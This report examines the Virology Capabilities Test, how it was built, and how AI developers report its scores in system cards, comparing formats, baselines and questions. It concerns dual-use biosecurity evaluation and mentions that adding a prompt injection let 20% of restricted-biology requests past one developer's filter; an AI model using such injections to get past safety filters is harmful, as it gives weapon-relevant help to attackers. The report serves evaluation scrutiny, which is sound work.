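# Virology Capabilities Test scores in AI developers' system cards

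## What the Virology Capabilities Test asks and how it was made

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Typically, an experiment has gone wrong, and the test-taker must work out why or choose what to do next. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, released VCT in April 2025 to measure how much practical help an AI model can give someone who works with viruses. VCT is a benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several large AI developers, describes benchmarks as sets of questions or tasks that are easy to repeat and give comparable results across models.

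Several developers run VCT on their new models and publish the result in a system card, the document they release with a model to report its safety tests. Some developers call this document a "model card" or "safety report", and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses "model report" for all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, begins with the model's general capabilities, then covers tests of its safeguards, honesty and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend).

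Reed and colleagues compared three such reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three included results on some version of VCT. But the o3 and Gemini reports used an easier answer format and an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final set. VCT percentages in different cards may therefore be scores on different tests.

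### Why developers test for this knowledge

SecureBio's work is based on the expectation that advances in biotechnology will quickly increase the number of people able to make and release a dangerous pathogen. SecureBio names Kevin Esvelt, a professor, as a co-founder and credits him with its founding framework, "Delay, Detect, Defend". Delay means slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, for instance by screening orders for custom-made DNA. Much of SecureBio's other work concerns detection, including a project that sequences the genetic material in a sample without deciding in advance which pathogen to look for. Its AI team tests whether models could help an attacker and looks for ways to prevent this.

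Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives one AI developer's reasons for running such tests. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.) A virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects, so the worst outcomes are unusually bad. The material obstacles have also shrunk, because DNA synthesis has become cheaper, reagent kits are standardised and basic laboratory equipment is easy to get. Know-how remains an obstacle, but unlike a website, a model lets a person stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure describe the problem and get an answer. In the TIME article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist who worked on VCT, told Chow that a fair number of people have tried to make biological weapons, and that lack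 of access to the right expertise was a major reason for their failure.

Developers address these worries in their safety frameworks, which set levels of capability at which a company must add protections. Anthropic reviewed the frameworks that frontier AI companies had published by July 2025 and found that all of them mentioned biological risk. According to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set the first level at about the same point, when a model could meaningfully help people with modest resources and a moderate scientific background. Companies rely partly on test results to decide whether a model has reached that level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on stricter protections as a precaution, because rising scores meant that it could no longer confidently rule out such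 help.

People disagree about how far an attacker could get with written knowledge. Ho and Berg report that sceptics point to manual skill that people acquire only by doing the work, and to the cost of a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg think both points have some force but that neither rules out the risk. The early laboratory evidence is limited. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight participants, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet, and saw no sign that the model helped. However, both groups did surprisingly well on fairly basic protocols, so the pilot is weak evidence about harder work. VCT covers only the part of laboratory know-how that a colleague could explain in words after hearing about the problem and looking at a picture.

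### From more than 500 questions to 322

Older biology benchmarks mostly missed that part. Ho and Berg compare VCT with the two others that appeared most often in system cards at the time. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, many of which resemble science quiz questions. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, includes a section in which the model has to find artificial errors that the test-maker has put into public laboratory protocols. Real mistakes may look quite different, and an attacker could consult the correct protocol. Ho and Berg conclude that VCT is substantially more informative about biological risk than either. Two SecureBio researchers commented on their article, but the difference in design that Ho and Berg describe is clear from the tests themselves.

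Researchers at SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety (a US nonprofit), the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC made VCT together, Chow reports. SecureBio's post *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, published at the time of the launch, gives the fullest account of how they made it.

The team asked for virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and those it recruited averaged just under six years. It found some through unsolicited emails, but the project was hard to explain that way. Much of the interest came from the 43rd annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, where the team talked to dozens of virologists. The recruits then wrote questions from their own laboratory experience, and there were more than 500 by the end of the submission phase.

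Every question next went through double-blind peer review, in which author and reviewer do not know each other's identity. Other experts checked the answer and edited the text. The team then tested the questions on non-experts who could search the web, and removed any that the non-experts could answer. SecureBio calls the questions "Google-proof" because of this last step. A model cannot do well on the remaining questions merely by finding facts that any patient searcher would find.

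The team discarded more than a third of the original pool, leaving 322 questions. Of these, 221 include an image. The other 101 form the text-only subset, and some published scores cover only that part of the test. VCT-V2, a revised version released in July 2026, has 279 questions.

Accounts differ on how many experts took part, though the difference does not affect any model's score. SecureBio says that 68 contributed questions. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the week of the launch, says that the makers developed the benchmark with 57 expert virologists. Possibly 68 people submitted questions and 57 of them wrote the ones that were kept, but neither SecureBio nor AI Frontiers says so.

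Under the review process, the correct answer to a VCT question is the one a few virologists agreed on, so a score measures how often a model agrees with them. SecureBio makes this point too, and suggests that models do well because their training data contain the combined opinion of many specialists, while a single virologist has only their own. The launch results do not directly test this interpretation. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and on these either the models or the experts may be wrong.

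### What the questions cover and how a model answers them

The test covers practical virology: isolating viruses, altering them genetically, growing cells in culture, and working out why any of these has failed. SecureBio chose dual-use methods, which serve vaccine research but could also help an attacker. It left out general molecular and cellular biology because the test is supposed to measure virology in particular, and it left out a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous to include.

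Because of the second exclusion, VCT does not directly measure a model's command of the most dangerous material. It covers only standard techniques that laboratories use every day for beneficial research, and SecureBio states that the test does not measure hazardousness as such. VCT scores are indirect evidence of a model's ability to help with dangerous work, because a model that can troubleshoot ordinary virology can probably troubleshoot the closely related methods that would worry a biosecurity expert. SecureBio has since built separate tests for some of what VCT omits. It describes one on general molecular biology and another on a few groups of human pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse.

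A typical question reads like a request for help from a more experienced colleague. In the general form Donoughe described to Chow, a researcher has been growing a certain virus in a certain type of cell, under stated conditions and for a stated time, and something has gone wrong. The model has to identify the most likely problem. Cai (2025), a member of SecureBio's AI team, describes another form in his talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, in which the model has to choose which of several factors the researcher should change and recognise which are irrelevant. He calls the test "pretty limited" in one respect, because each question is a single exchange, while a real user could ask a follow-up question or try the first suggestion and come back with the result.

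The images are original micrographs (photographs taken through a microscope) and other photographs, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The test includes them because much troubleshooting depends on what a culture or a gel looks like. The virologist who wrote the SecureBio post recalls troubleshooting this way during doctoral work, by showing colleagues pictures of cells and the relevant lab notebook pages and asking what to try next.

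The same question can appear in more than one answer format, and two formats recur in system cards. In the multiple-response format, the model must pick every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones, and a partly correct selection earns nothing. In the single-select format, the model picks one answer from several options. In a third, open-ended format, the model writes its own answer, and a grader compares it with a rubric listing the points a good answer should contain. Ho and Berg note that SecureBio recommends the multiple-response format, that the human experts also answered in it, and that it is harder for models than either alternative.

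Google DeepMind and some others reported results on "VMQA", which was VCT's earlier name, according to Ho and Berg.

### How the test reached the developers

Chow reports that the researchers sent their results to the large AI companies months before publication. xAI acknowledged the work in a draft risk management framework in February 2025. When the test launched that April, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise.

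Part of the money for VCT came from the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum supported the test through the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme, and says the dataset is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biology. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), reviewing 2025 in *SecureBio AI*, say that SecureBio has also licensed evaluations to multiple frontier developers, which makes the organisation more stable than one-off projects would.

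The same review states that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's benchmarks and evaluations. Mueller and Donoughe are counting all of SecureBio's tests, of which VCT is the best known, and they include mentions in risk management frameworks as well as in model cards. A company can therefore be on the list without having published a VCT score for any model. For example, Ho and Berg found that in its February 2025 draft, xAI said it had "examined utilizing" four biological tests but gave no results.

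Because the test is widely distributed, a developer could train a model on the questions and inflate its score. SecureBio forbids firms to train on any part of its evaluations. It also keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the shared ones. A model that had memorised the shared questions should do noticeably worse on the private ones. SecureBio adds canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that make leaked questions easy to find online. It also withholds the answers to tests that it keeps and runs on a developer's behalf. A developer that marks its own VCT results must have the answers, so only the ban and the checks for leaks and memorisation protect the test in that case.

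Both AI developers and SecureBio run the test. SecureBio sometimes runs it on models that are not yet public. In April 2026 it had a week's access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and ran VCT on the later one. SecureBio asks developers to cover the costs of some of this work. It says that this funding never depends on the results and that its public reports disclose it. The European Commission's AI Office has hired a consortium that includes SecureBio. Over three years, SecureBio is to build VCT and other ready-made tests into the Commission's own assessments of AI models under the EU's AI Act (SecureBio, 2026).

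## Scores in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI began reporting results on SecureBio's virology questions under the heading "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology" before VCT launched. From December 2024 to May 2026, it described the evaluation as a set of 350 questions. In September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra, it described the 322 questions of the released test and the multiple-response format. It also changed the human score it compares its models with, from 40% to 22.1% and then to 31%. o1 scored 59% in 2024 and Astra scored 55.78% in 2026, but they answered in different formats, so Astra's lower score does not mean that it knows less virology.

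### Single-select results from o1 to o3

OpenAI's results go back at least to the *o1 system card* (2024), dated 5 December 2024. o1 scored 59% on the 350 questions in the single-select format, which OpenAI called "a meaningful uplift of 18% over GPT-4o", an older model. OpenAI tested a "post-mitigation" version of o1, meaning one that had been through safety training. It also keeps "pre-mitigation" versions of its models for worst-case testing, which have not been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

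In OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from 31 January 2025, the smaller o3-mini scored 53% after mitigation, and o1 still had the highest score at 59%. OpenAI added a human comparison in this card. Every model in the chart scored above SecureBio's human average, but the text does not give that average as a number.

Soon afterwards OpenAI tested deep research, a system that searches the web in many steps and writes reports. According to OpenAI's *deep research system card*, the pre-mitigation version scored 62% and the post-mitigation version scored 55%, both with browsing. The seven-point gap is about 25 of the 350 questions. Refusals are the most likely cause, since VCT deals with dual-use methods that a safety-trained model may decline to discuss, but OpenAI does not explain the gap. The pre-mitigation version scored three points above o1's published score, and the post-mitigation version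 scored four points below it, even with browsing.

Browsing can inflate a score if the model finds the answers online, a problem that OpenAI calls contamination. In the same card, deep research solved 56.8% of the college-level hacking challenges, but only 39% once OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions on the web. OpenAI describes the virology set as fully uncontaminated and says that browsing improved performance there because the model found useful information, without accessing earlier solutions. The card's text does not include a virology score for deep research without browsing, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

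GPT-4o's score can be calculated from these cards. It is 41% if OpenAI's "18%" means percentage points. In the deep research card, the pre-mitigation model scored 21 points higher than GPT-4o, which also gives 41%.

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, from 16 April 2025, gives an average human baseline of 40%. The set again has 350 single-select questions, now described as "fully held-out", a term for questions kept out of a model's training data. OpenAI says that all the models in its chart, including GPT-4o, scored above the baseline. If GPT-4o scored 41%, its margin was about one point, or three or four questions, while deep research before mitigation was more than 20 points above the baseline.

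The PDF and web versions of OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini both show the results in a chart and do not give the numbers in the text. (OpenAI dates the web version 1 March 2024. This is plainly a mistake, because the card refers to deep research, which was released later.) The 43.8% that SecureBio reported for o3 when VCT launched is not a substitute, because SecureBio used the harder multiple-response format.

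In the April card, OpenAI also explains that it calculates its 95% confidence intervals by resampling a model's repeated attempts at each question. This method captures variation between attempts at the same question but does not fully capture variation from the choice of questions. OpenAI acknowledges that the intervals can therefore be too narrow.

### How the 350 questions relate to SecureBio's 322

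None of these cards explains how OpenAI's 350 questions relate to the 322 that SecureBio released. OpenAI was already using its set four months before the launch, so the 350 may be the questions that remained late in SecureBio's review. That would fit Reed and colleagues' finding that the o3 result came from an early version of the set.

If SecureBio only removed 28 more questions before release, the effect on scores was limited. A score of 59% on 350 questions is about 206 correct answers. If o1 had answered all 28 removed questions correctly, its score on the remaining 322 would be about 55%. If it had answered them all incorrectly, its score would be about 64%. The real difference was probably much smaller than in either of these extreme cases. However, SecureBio may also have replaced or rewritten questions in those months, which would make this calculation invalid.

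In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025), one table has a row for "Multimodal troubleshooting virology", which OpenAI ran itself, and another row for an outside assessment in which SecureBio used the "Virology Capabilities Test". OpenAI does not mention that the two are related, so a reader who doesn't know their history could take them for separate tests on the same subject.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published on 4 May 2026, still gives the number of questions as 350, more than a year after the release of the 322-question version. Its sentence describing the set is identical to the one in the o3 card. Either OpenAI was still running the early set, or it had switched and left the old description in place. The human baseline in the May card comes from the released version of VCT, which makes a leftover description plausible but does not confirm it, because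 OpenAI could have changed the baseline without changing the questions.

### A new baseline and a harder format

OpenAI kept using the evaluation as its models improved. In July 2025, it tested ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, on the same 350 questions with the same 40% baseline. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 both list virology first among the biological tests.

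By May 2026, OpenAI was using a different baseline. It states in the GPT-5.5 Instant card that all models exceed "the median domain expert baseline of 22.1%". "Median" is probably a mistake, because SecureBio gave this figure as an average when VCT launched, and OpenAI calls it a mean in its later card for Astra.

The experts who scored 22.1% answered in the multiple-response format, so replacing the 40% baseline with theirs makes sense only if OpenAI also switched its evaluation to that format. In the May card, OpenAI describes the evaluation only as multiple choice and doesn't say how many answers a model had to select. If GPT-5.5 Instant was still answering single-select questions, the human baseline fell by almost half without the test getting any harder.

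There is some evidence that the format had changed by about this time. In the card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI calls one of the evaluations "Multi-Select Virology Troubleshooting". OpenAI expected the model to match or beat GPT-5.5 on the biological tests, and this was the only evaluation on which it scored lower.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, describes the test conditions much more clearly. OpenAI used 322 questions, each with four to ten statements, in the multiple-response format with exact-match scoring (no partial credit). OpenAI says it followed SecureBio's preferred settings. Astra scored 55.78%.

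OpenAI compared this score with a new threshold of 31%, its estimate of the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It rounded this figure up from 30.8%, the score of the expert at the 78th percentile among 36 virologists in SecureBio's preprint. Earlier cards had used an average or typical expert for comparison. Astra scored almost 25 points above the new threshold.

Astra has a second score, 63.11%, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI used probes to detect the refusals and calls the result a conservative upper bound, meaning that it would rather overstate what the model can do than understate it. The two scores differ by 7.33 points, or about 24 questions. If refusals earned nothing in the lower score, Astra refused about 7% of the questions and got about 60% of the others right. Neither score equals a whole number of questions out of 322, so OpenAI probably averaged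 over repeated attempts, and both scores would fit an average of five.

The upper bound rises whenever a model refuses more, even if its knowledge stays the same, as OpenAI warns in the Astra card. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the biological evaluations, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training.

OpenAI seems to have moved away from using helpful-only models for these tests. In the April and July 2025 cards, it listed training a helpful-only version among its methods for drawing out a model's full ability. In the cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and Astra, the corresponding sentence lists only prompting and scaffolding, which is software built around a model to help it with a task. Counting refusals as correct may have partly replaced the use of helpful-only models. This method is cruder because it assumes that the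 model would have answered every refused question correctly.

How long a model reasons before answering can also affect its score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says that the company tests capabilities at the highest reasoning effort to get an upper bound. OpenAI does not mention reasoning effort in its virology results for o1, o3 or Astra.

The closest comparison with Astra's 55.78% in the same format is SecureBio's 43.8% for o3 in April 2025. The 12-point difference suggests real progress over 17 months, although different organisations ran the two tests. The gain over more recent models may be small. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for OpenAI's previous flagship, which SecureBio ran without Codex, OpenAI's coding software.

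### What the result contributed to the High decisions

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could give meaningful help to novices trying to create known biological threats. In the Astra card, OpenAI says it uses virology questions to judge this because it believes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people pick up through practice.

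OpenAI did not rate a model "High" solely for beating the average human on the virology questions. GPT-4o and every later model in OpenAI's charts had beaten that average. OpenAI rated o1 "Medium", one level below High, because o1 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat. The company argued that non-experts would still lack hands-on laboratory skills, which the models could not replace. The virology result was one of ten chemical and biological evaluations in the o1 system card.

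OpenAI became less confident over the next few months. It wrote in the deep research card that several biology evaluations showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Its best virology score had risen only from 59% to 62%, and the 62% came from a model with browsing and without safety training. The virology results alone are therefore unlikely to explain the change in tone. In April 2025, OpenAI repeated the warning for o3 and o4-mini and decided that neither model had reached High.

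In the ChatGPT agent system card of 17 July 2025, OpenAI said it was treating the launch as High capability as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, that the new model was slightly more capable, and that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold.

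The virology questions did not provide this extra step. OpenAI tested a helpful-only version of the agent with browsing, which should have favoured a high score, but it did no better than earlier models. Like all of them, it scored above the 40% baseline.

SecureBio tested the agent separately for OpenAI and found much the same. It entered 25 VCT questions by hand in the chat interface. Fifteen were hard for o3, which had answered them correctly in at most three of ten runs. The other ten were controls that o3 always got right, including five that were easy for o3 but not for other models. The agent answered the controls correctly and failed on the hard questions. Because SecureBio chose the questions to expose a difference from o3, the result cannot be converted into a VCT percentage. It is decent evidence that web access did not let the agent solve questions that o3 could not.

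The agent did improve on questions that depended mainly on a thorough search of the literature. SecureBio chose ten such questions from World-Class Biology, another of its benchmarks, and the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio's testers also found the agent better than earlier models at giving accurate citations and at handling several parts of a complex request at once. These results and the assessments by outside experts fit OpenAI's claim of an incremental improvement much better than the flat virology result does.

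In May 2026 GPT-5.5 Instant became the first of OpenAI's fast "Instant" models that the company treated as High in biology. OpenAI reported four biological evaluations of the model. It scored below the expert baselines on ProtocolQA, which asks how to correct errors in published laboratory protocols, and on TroubleshootingBench, a similar test based on unpublished protocols. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, it passed the 80% baseline only if refusals and partial answers counted as successes. The virology test was the only one on which OpenAI reports that the model exceeded the baseline without this allowance. OpenAI does not say how much the virology result influenced its decision to treat the model as High in biology. It cites test results as the reason for treating the model as High in cybersecurity, but gives no such reason for biology.

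Two months later OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied the High level to all three models in that family, Sol, Terra and Luna.

OpenAI ran four evaluations for the High level, and Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of them, including virology. It fell short on ProtocolQA, scoring 45.37% against a threshold of 54%, even with refusals counted as correct. Based on these results, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High, again as a precaution, and said that laboratory studies with human participants might eventually change its conclusion. OpenAI used separate tests of biological design to judge that Astra was below "Critical", the next level up, and virology played no direct part in that decision.

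OpenAI may soon drop the virology evaluation from its cards. It says that two of the evaluations Astra passed may have become saturated, meaning models now score too high for the results to be informative, and that it is considering retiring them. It does not say which two they are.

### Published results and conditions

The table lists what OpenAI states in writing about its own runs of the virology evaluation. "Chart only" means the text has no score, and "not stated" means the text does not specify the condition for this evaluation.

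| Model and date of card | Score | Questions | Format | Human baseline | Browsing | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 5 December 2024 | 59% | 350 | Single-select | Not stated | Not stated | Post-mitigation |
| o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | 53% | 350 | Single-select | Average human; number not stated | Not stated | Post-mitigation |
| Deep research, early 2025 | 55% | 350 | Single-select | Average human; number not stated | Yes | Post-mitigation |
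| Deep research, early 2025 | 62% | 350 | Single-select | Average human; number not stated | Yes | Pre-mitigation |
| o3 and o4-mini, 16 April 2025 | Chart only | 350 | Single-select | 40%, average human | Not stated | Not stated |
| ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | Chart only | 350 | Multiple choice; number of answers to select not stated | 40%, average human | Yes | Helpful-only |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, 4 May 2026 | Chart only | 350 | Multiple choice; number of answers to select not stated | 22.1%, "median" domain expert | Not stated | Not stated |
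| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 55.78%; 63.11% with refusals counted as correct | 322 | Multiple-response, exact-match scoring | 31%, estimated 80th-percentile expert | Not stated | With refusal training |

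## Scores in the system cards of Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta

xAI published VCT scores for six Grok models between August 2025 and August 2026, ranging from 54% to 71%. Meta reported 23.8% for Code World Model, a much smaller model for writing code and reasoning about it. Grok 4.6 also has a score of 47.8% on "Biosecurity VCT", which looks like a sharp fall from the 61% of Grok 4.1. However, Biosecurity VCT is a different test. On VCT itself, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%.

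### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Reed and colleagues named only two spring 2025 reports, those for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as using the easier answer format and the early questions. This suggests that Anthropic tested Claude 4 on something closer to the released test. Google DeepMind called the test VMQA, so its result is easy to miss in a search for "VCT".

TakeOverBench's web page *Biological weapons development* tracks models' results in this area, using VCT in preference to other benchmarks. It quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which calls VCT "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". The page concludes that VCT is closer than the alternatives to an agreed standard for comparing laboratories. These sources do not show whether Anthropic kept reporting VCT in its 2026 cards, for models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5, or what Google has reported since Gemini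 2.5 Pro.

According to Ho and Berg, benchmarks are the only biorisk evaluations that readers can easily compare between laboratories. But developers have to use the same questions, run the test in the same way and say how they ran it. When they don't, comparison is hard even between models from one company, as xAI's cards show.

### xAI's text-only results in 2025

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card*, dated 20 August 2025, reports scores for two versions of the model. The version that businesses connect to their own software through an API scored 60%. Grok 4 Web, the version in xAI's consumer apps, scored 71%. Both answered only the text-only subset, and xAI removed its safeguards for the test.

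xAI does not explain the 11-point gap, which is about 11 of the 101 questions. Grok 4 Web was not better at biology in general. It scored 44% on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where the API version scored 47%. On the biology questions of WMDP the two were a point apart. Web search is a possible cause, but xAI doesn't say whether either version could search during the test, and search would have had to help on VCT without helping on BioLP-Bench. Some of the gap could also be chance, since a set of 101 questions leaves a margin of several points on each score. In later cards xAI lists only the API version's score as Grok 4's result.

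xAI compared these scores with the 22.1% of human experts and concluded that both versions "achieve superhuman performance" at finding problems in virology experiments. The company has two gaps to fill before that comparison is secure. It gives no separate expert score for the text-only subset, and it does not say how many answers Grok 4 had to select for each question. If Grok 4 picked a single answer, it had an easier task than the experts did, and even the older o1 scored 59% that way.

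xAI nevertheless took the result seriously. It named Grok 4's biology capabilities as its area of highest concern and put filters on all its products to block detailed help with critical steps towards a biological weapon. It also cautioned that a high score on these tests means more capability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk". With its safeguards in place, xAI judged the overall risk of malicious use to be low.

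A month later, xAI tested a cheaper and faster model. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it scored 54.5% on the text-only subset, again without safeguards and with its optional reasoning switched on. This time xAI gave no human baseline and compared the model with Grok 4 instead. On VCT, the difference from the API version of Grok 4 was 5.5 points, or about six questions. xAI concluded that Grok 4 Fast came close to the larger model's dual-use capabilities but remained below them, and the company kept its filters in place.

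xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from 17 November, confirms the score of 61% for the version that reasons before it answers, Grok 4.1 Thinking. xAI again used only text questions and removed the safeguards. It describes VCT as a multiple-choice benchmark, which still leaves the number of answers open. Grok 4 appears next to the new model at 60%, and the experts at 22%. A one-point gain on 101 questions is a single question, so VCT gives no reason to think that Grok 4.1 knew more practical virology than Grok 4.

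On BioLP-Bench, by contrast, Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 37%, ten points below Grok 4 and one point below the human baseline of 38%. BioLP-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test both concern laboratory troubleshooting, and xAI had called Grok 4 superhuman on both. Three months later, Grok 4.1 Thinking was above the human baseline only on the Virology Capabilities Test.

xAI's conclusion was also more cautious in November. It wrote that Grok 4.1 performed much like Grok 4 and "other frontier models" on the chemical and biological tests, although its table of results includes no model from another developer. It added that human baselines probably underestimate experts who have experience in a question's particular domain. This caveat is less relevant to VCT than to some of the other tests, because VCT's experts answered questions in their own areas.

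The company kept its input filters, which screen users' requests before the model answers. In its own tests, the filter missed 3% of requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20% when the tester added a prompt injection, which is text meant to trick the filter. VCT scores measured without safeguards therefore show what the model can do without protections that ordinary users normally face, but that some determined users might get past.

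### A lower score for the same model

In April 2026, xAI lowered Grok 4's VCT score from 60% in the November card to 55% in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). It gives no reason for the change. The new model, Grok 4.20, scored 54%. Grok 4's eight other results in the same table, on tests of biology, chemistry, hacking and manipulation, all match the November figures. So something about the VCT run or its marking had changed, while the other results were probably carried over.

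One possible explanation is that xAI switched to the full set of questions. It reused much of the November wording in the April card but left out the sentence saying that it used only VCT's text questions. It also credited Grok 4.20 with better use of images. Adding VCT's image questions could easily have moved Grok 4's score by five points.

The other results in the card make this less convincing. On FigQA, which tests whether a model can interpret figures from biology papers, Grok 4 scored 29% and Grok 4.20 scored 66%. xAI attributes the gain to training on images. More than two-thirds of the full VCT questions include an image, so Grok 4.20 should have had an advantage, but it scored one point lower than Grok 4. Grok 4 would also have needed to get about 53% of the image questions right to average 55% overall, which is high for a model that did so badly on FigQA. Images in VCT may matter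 less than those in FigQA, or xAI may have changed the instructions or the marking. The card does not contain enough information to tell which explanation is right.

On this evidence, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 were about equally good at VCT. Grok 4.1 scored 61% in the November card, one point above Grok 4, and Grok 4.20 scored 54% in the April card, one point below Grok 4. Grok 4's own score fell from 60% to 55% between the two cards, which accounts for most of the seven-point difference between the newer models.

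xAI reports the April scores for the model before it added safeguards. Grok 4.20 can also run as several agents working together, but the VCT score is for the single-agent mode. The company repeated its November conclusion almost word for word, including a statement that the model performs worse than humans on CloningScenarios, a test about genetic cloning. That was no longer true. Grok 4.20 scored 67% on CloningScenarios and the human baseline was 60%. Some of the April text is evidently left over from the earlier card, and this makes the surrounding descriptions less reliable as a guide to what xAI did.

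### Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and "Biosecurity VCT"

By the summer of 2026, xAI was also doing business as SpaceXAI, and it published its next model cards under that name. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, gives a VCT score of 65.5% for Grok 4.5. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August and revised five days later, gives 67.4% for Grok 4.6 and repeats the 65.5% for Grok 4.5. Both models ran at "high" reasoning effort. SpaceXAI says that VCT "presents multimodal virology problems", but this does not establish that the company used the image questions.

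The two later models seem to have answered all 322 questions, while Grok 4 Fast, according to xAI, answered the 101-question text-only subset. The later models' scores of 65.5% and 67.4% match 211 and 217 correct answers out of 322, and no whole number of correct answers out of 101 rounds to either score. Grok 4 Fast's 54.5% matches 55 out of 101, and no whole number out of 322 rounds to it. This inference assumes that each score comes from one run, because an average over several runs could produce any of these figures.

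Directly after the VCT result, the same card reports that Grok 4.6 scored 47.8% on Biosecurity VCT, which SpaceXAI calls an internal "companion" to VCT. The test consists of dual-use troubleshooting items, and its score combines items the model should answer with items it should refuse. Grok 4.5 scored 44.1%, so the newer model did slightly better on this test too. The card cites the same reference for both tests, which makes them easier to confuse.

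A Biosecurity VCT score doesn't mean the same thing as a VCT score because of the mixture of items. A model might lose points because it lacks knowledge or because it answers a question it was supposed to refuse, so a knowledgeable model could still score low. SpaceXAI ran its biological tests without production safeguards unless it states otherwise, and it doesn't explain how it marked refusals.

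The apparent fall from 61% for Grok 4.1 to 47.8% for Grok 4.6 is therefore due to a change of test. On VCT, the score rose by about six points. It is unclear how much of that rise is progress, because Grok 4.1 answered only text questions and SpaceXAI does not name the question set for Grok 4.6. The comparison between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 is more reliable because both scores appear in one table under one description. SpaceXAI calls the difference of 1.9 points "a small VCT uptick". On a set of 322 questions, that would be six questions. On an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, Grok 4.6 scored 79.6%, down from 87.0%.

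Two versions of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describe the model's safeguards differently. In the July version, SpaceXAI says that safeguards were on for WMDP but doesn't say whether they were on for the VCT. In the other version, apparently a later one, it says that it ran the biological tests without any safeguards. The VCT and WMDP scores are the same to one decimal place in both versions, so it is much more likely that SpaceXAI corrected a wrong description than that it reran the tests. If safeguards did affect the VCT run, refusals may have lowered the 65.5% score.

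SpaceXAI was much less concerned by these scores than xAI had been by Grok 4's. In 2025 the company considered 60% superhuman. In July 2026 it described Grok 4.5's dual-use knowledge, with 65.5% on VCT, as "solid but sub-threshold", and said this indicated limited practical help for someone who already has training. It also judged Grok 4.6 to be below the thresholds in its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Neither card gives a threshold as a VCT score.

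If there is a threshold for VCT alone, it must be above 67.4%, which is more than three times the expert average. Both cards also omit the human baseline from their VCT results, so someone who reads only the cards would not learn that the models scored far above virologists. Expert performance isn't necessarily the right threshold, since answering questions is only part of what an attacker would need. But SpaceXAI does not explain why a model that outscores trained virologists at troubleshooting would be of little use to a trained person.

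Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%, more than 11 points above GPT-6 Astra's 55.78%. But SpaceXAI, unlike OpenAI, does not state the question format or how answers were marked. Grok 4.6's lead is substantial if both models were tested under the same rules, but if it chose one answer per question or received partial credit, a test under matching rules could erase or reverse that lead.

### Meta's Code World Model

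Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, dated 11 May 2026, gives far more detail about a much lower score. Code World Model (CWM) has 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Meta released it with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Meta compared CWM with three models from 2025, so the report's results provide little information about the most capable models of 2026.

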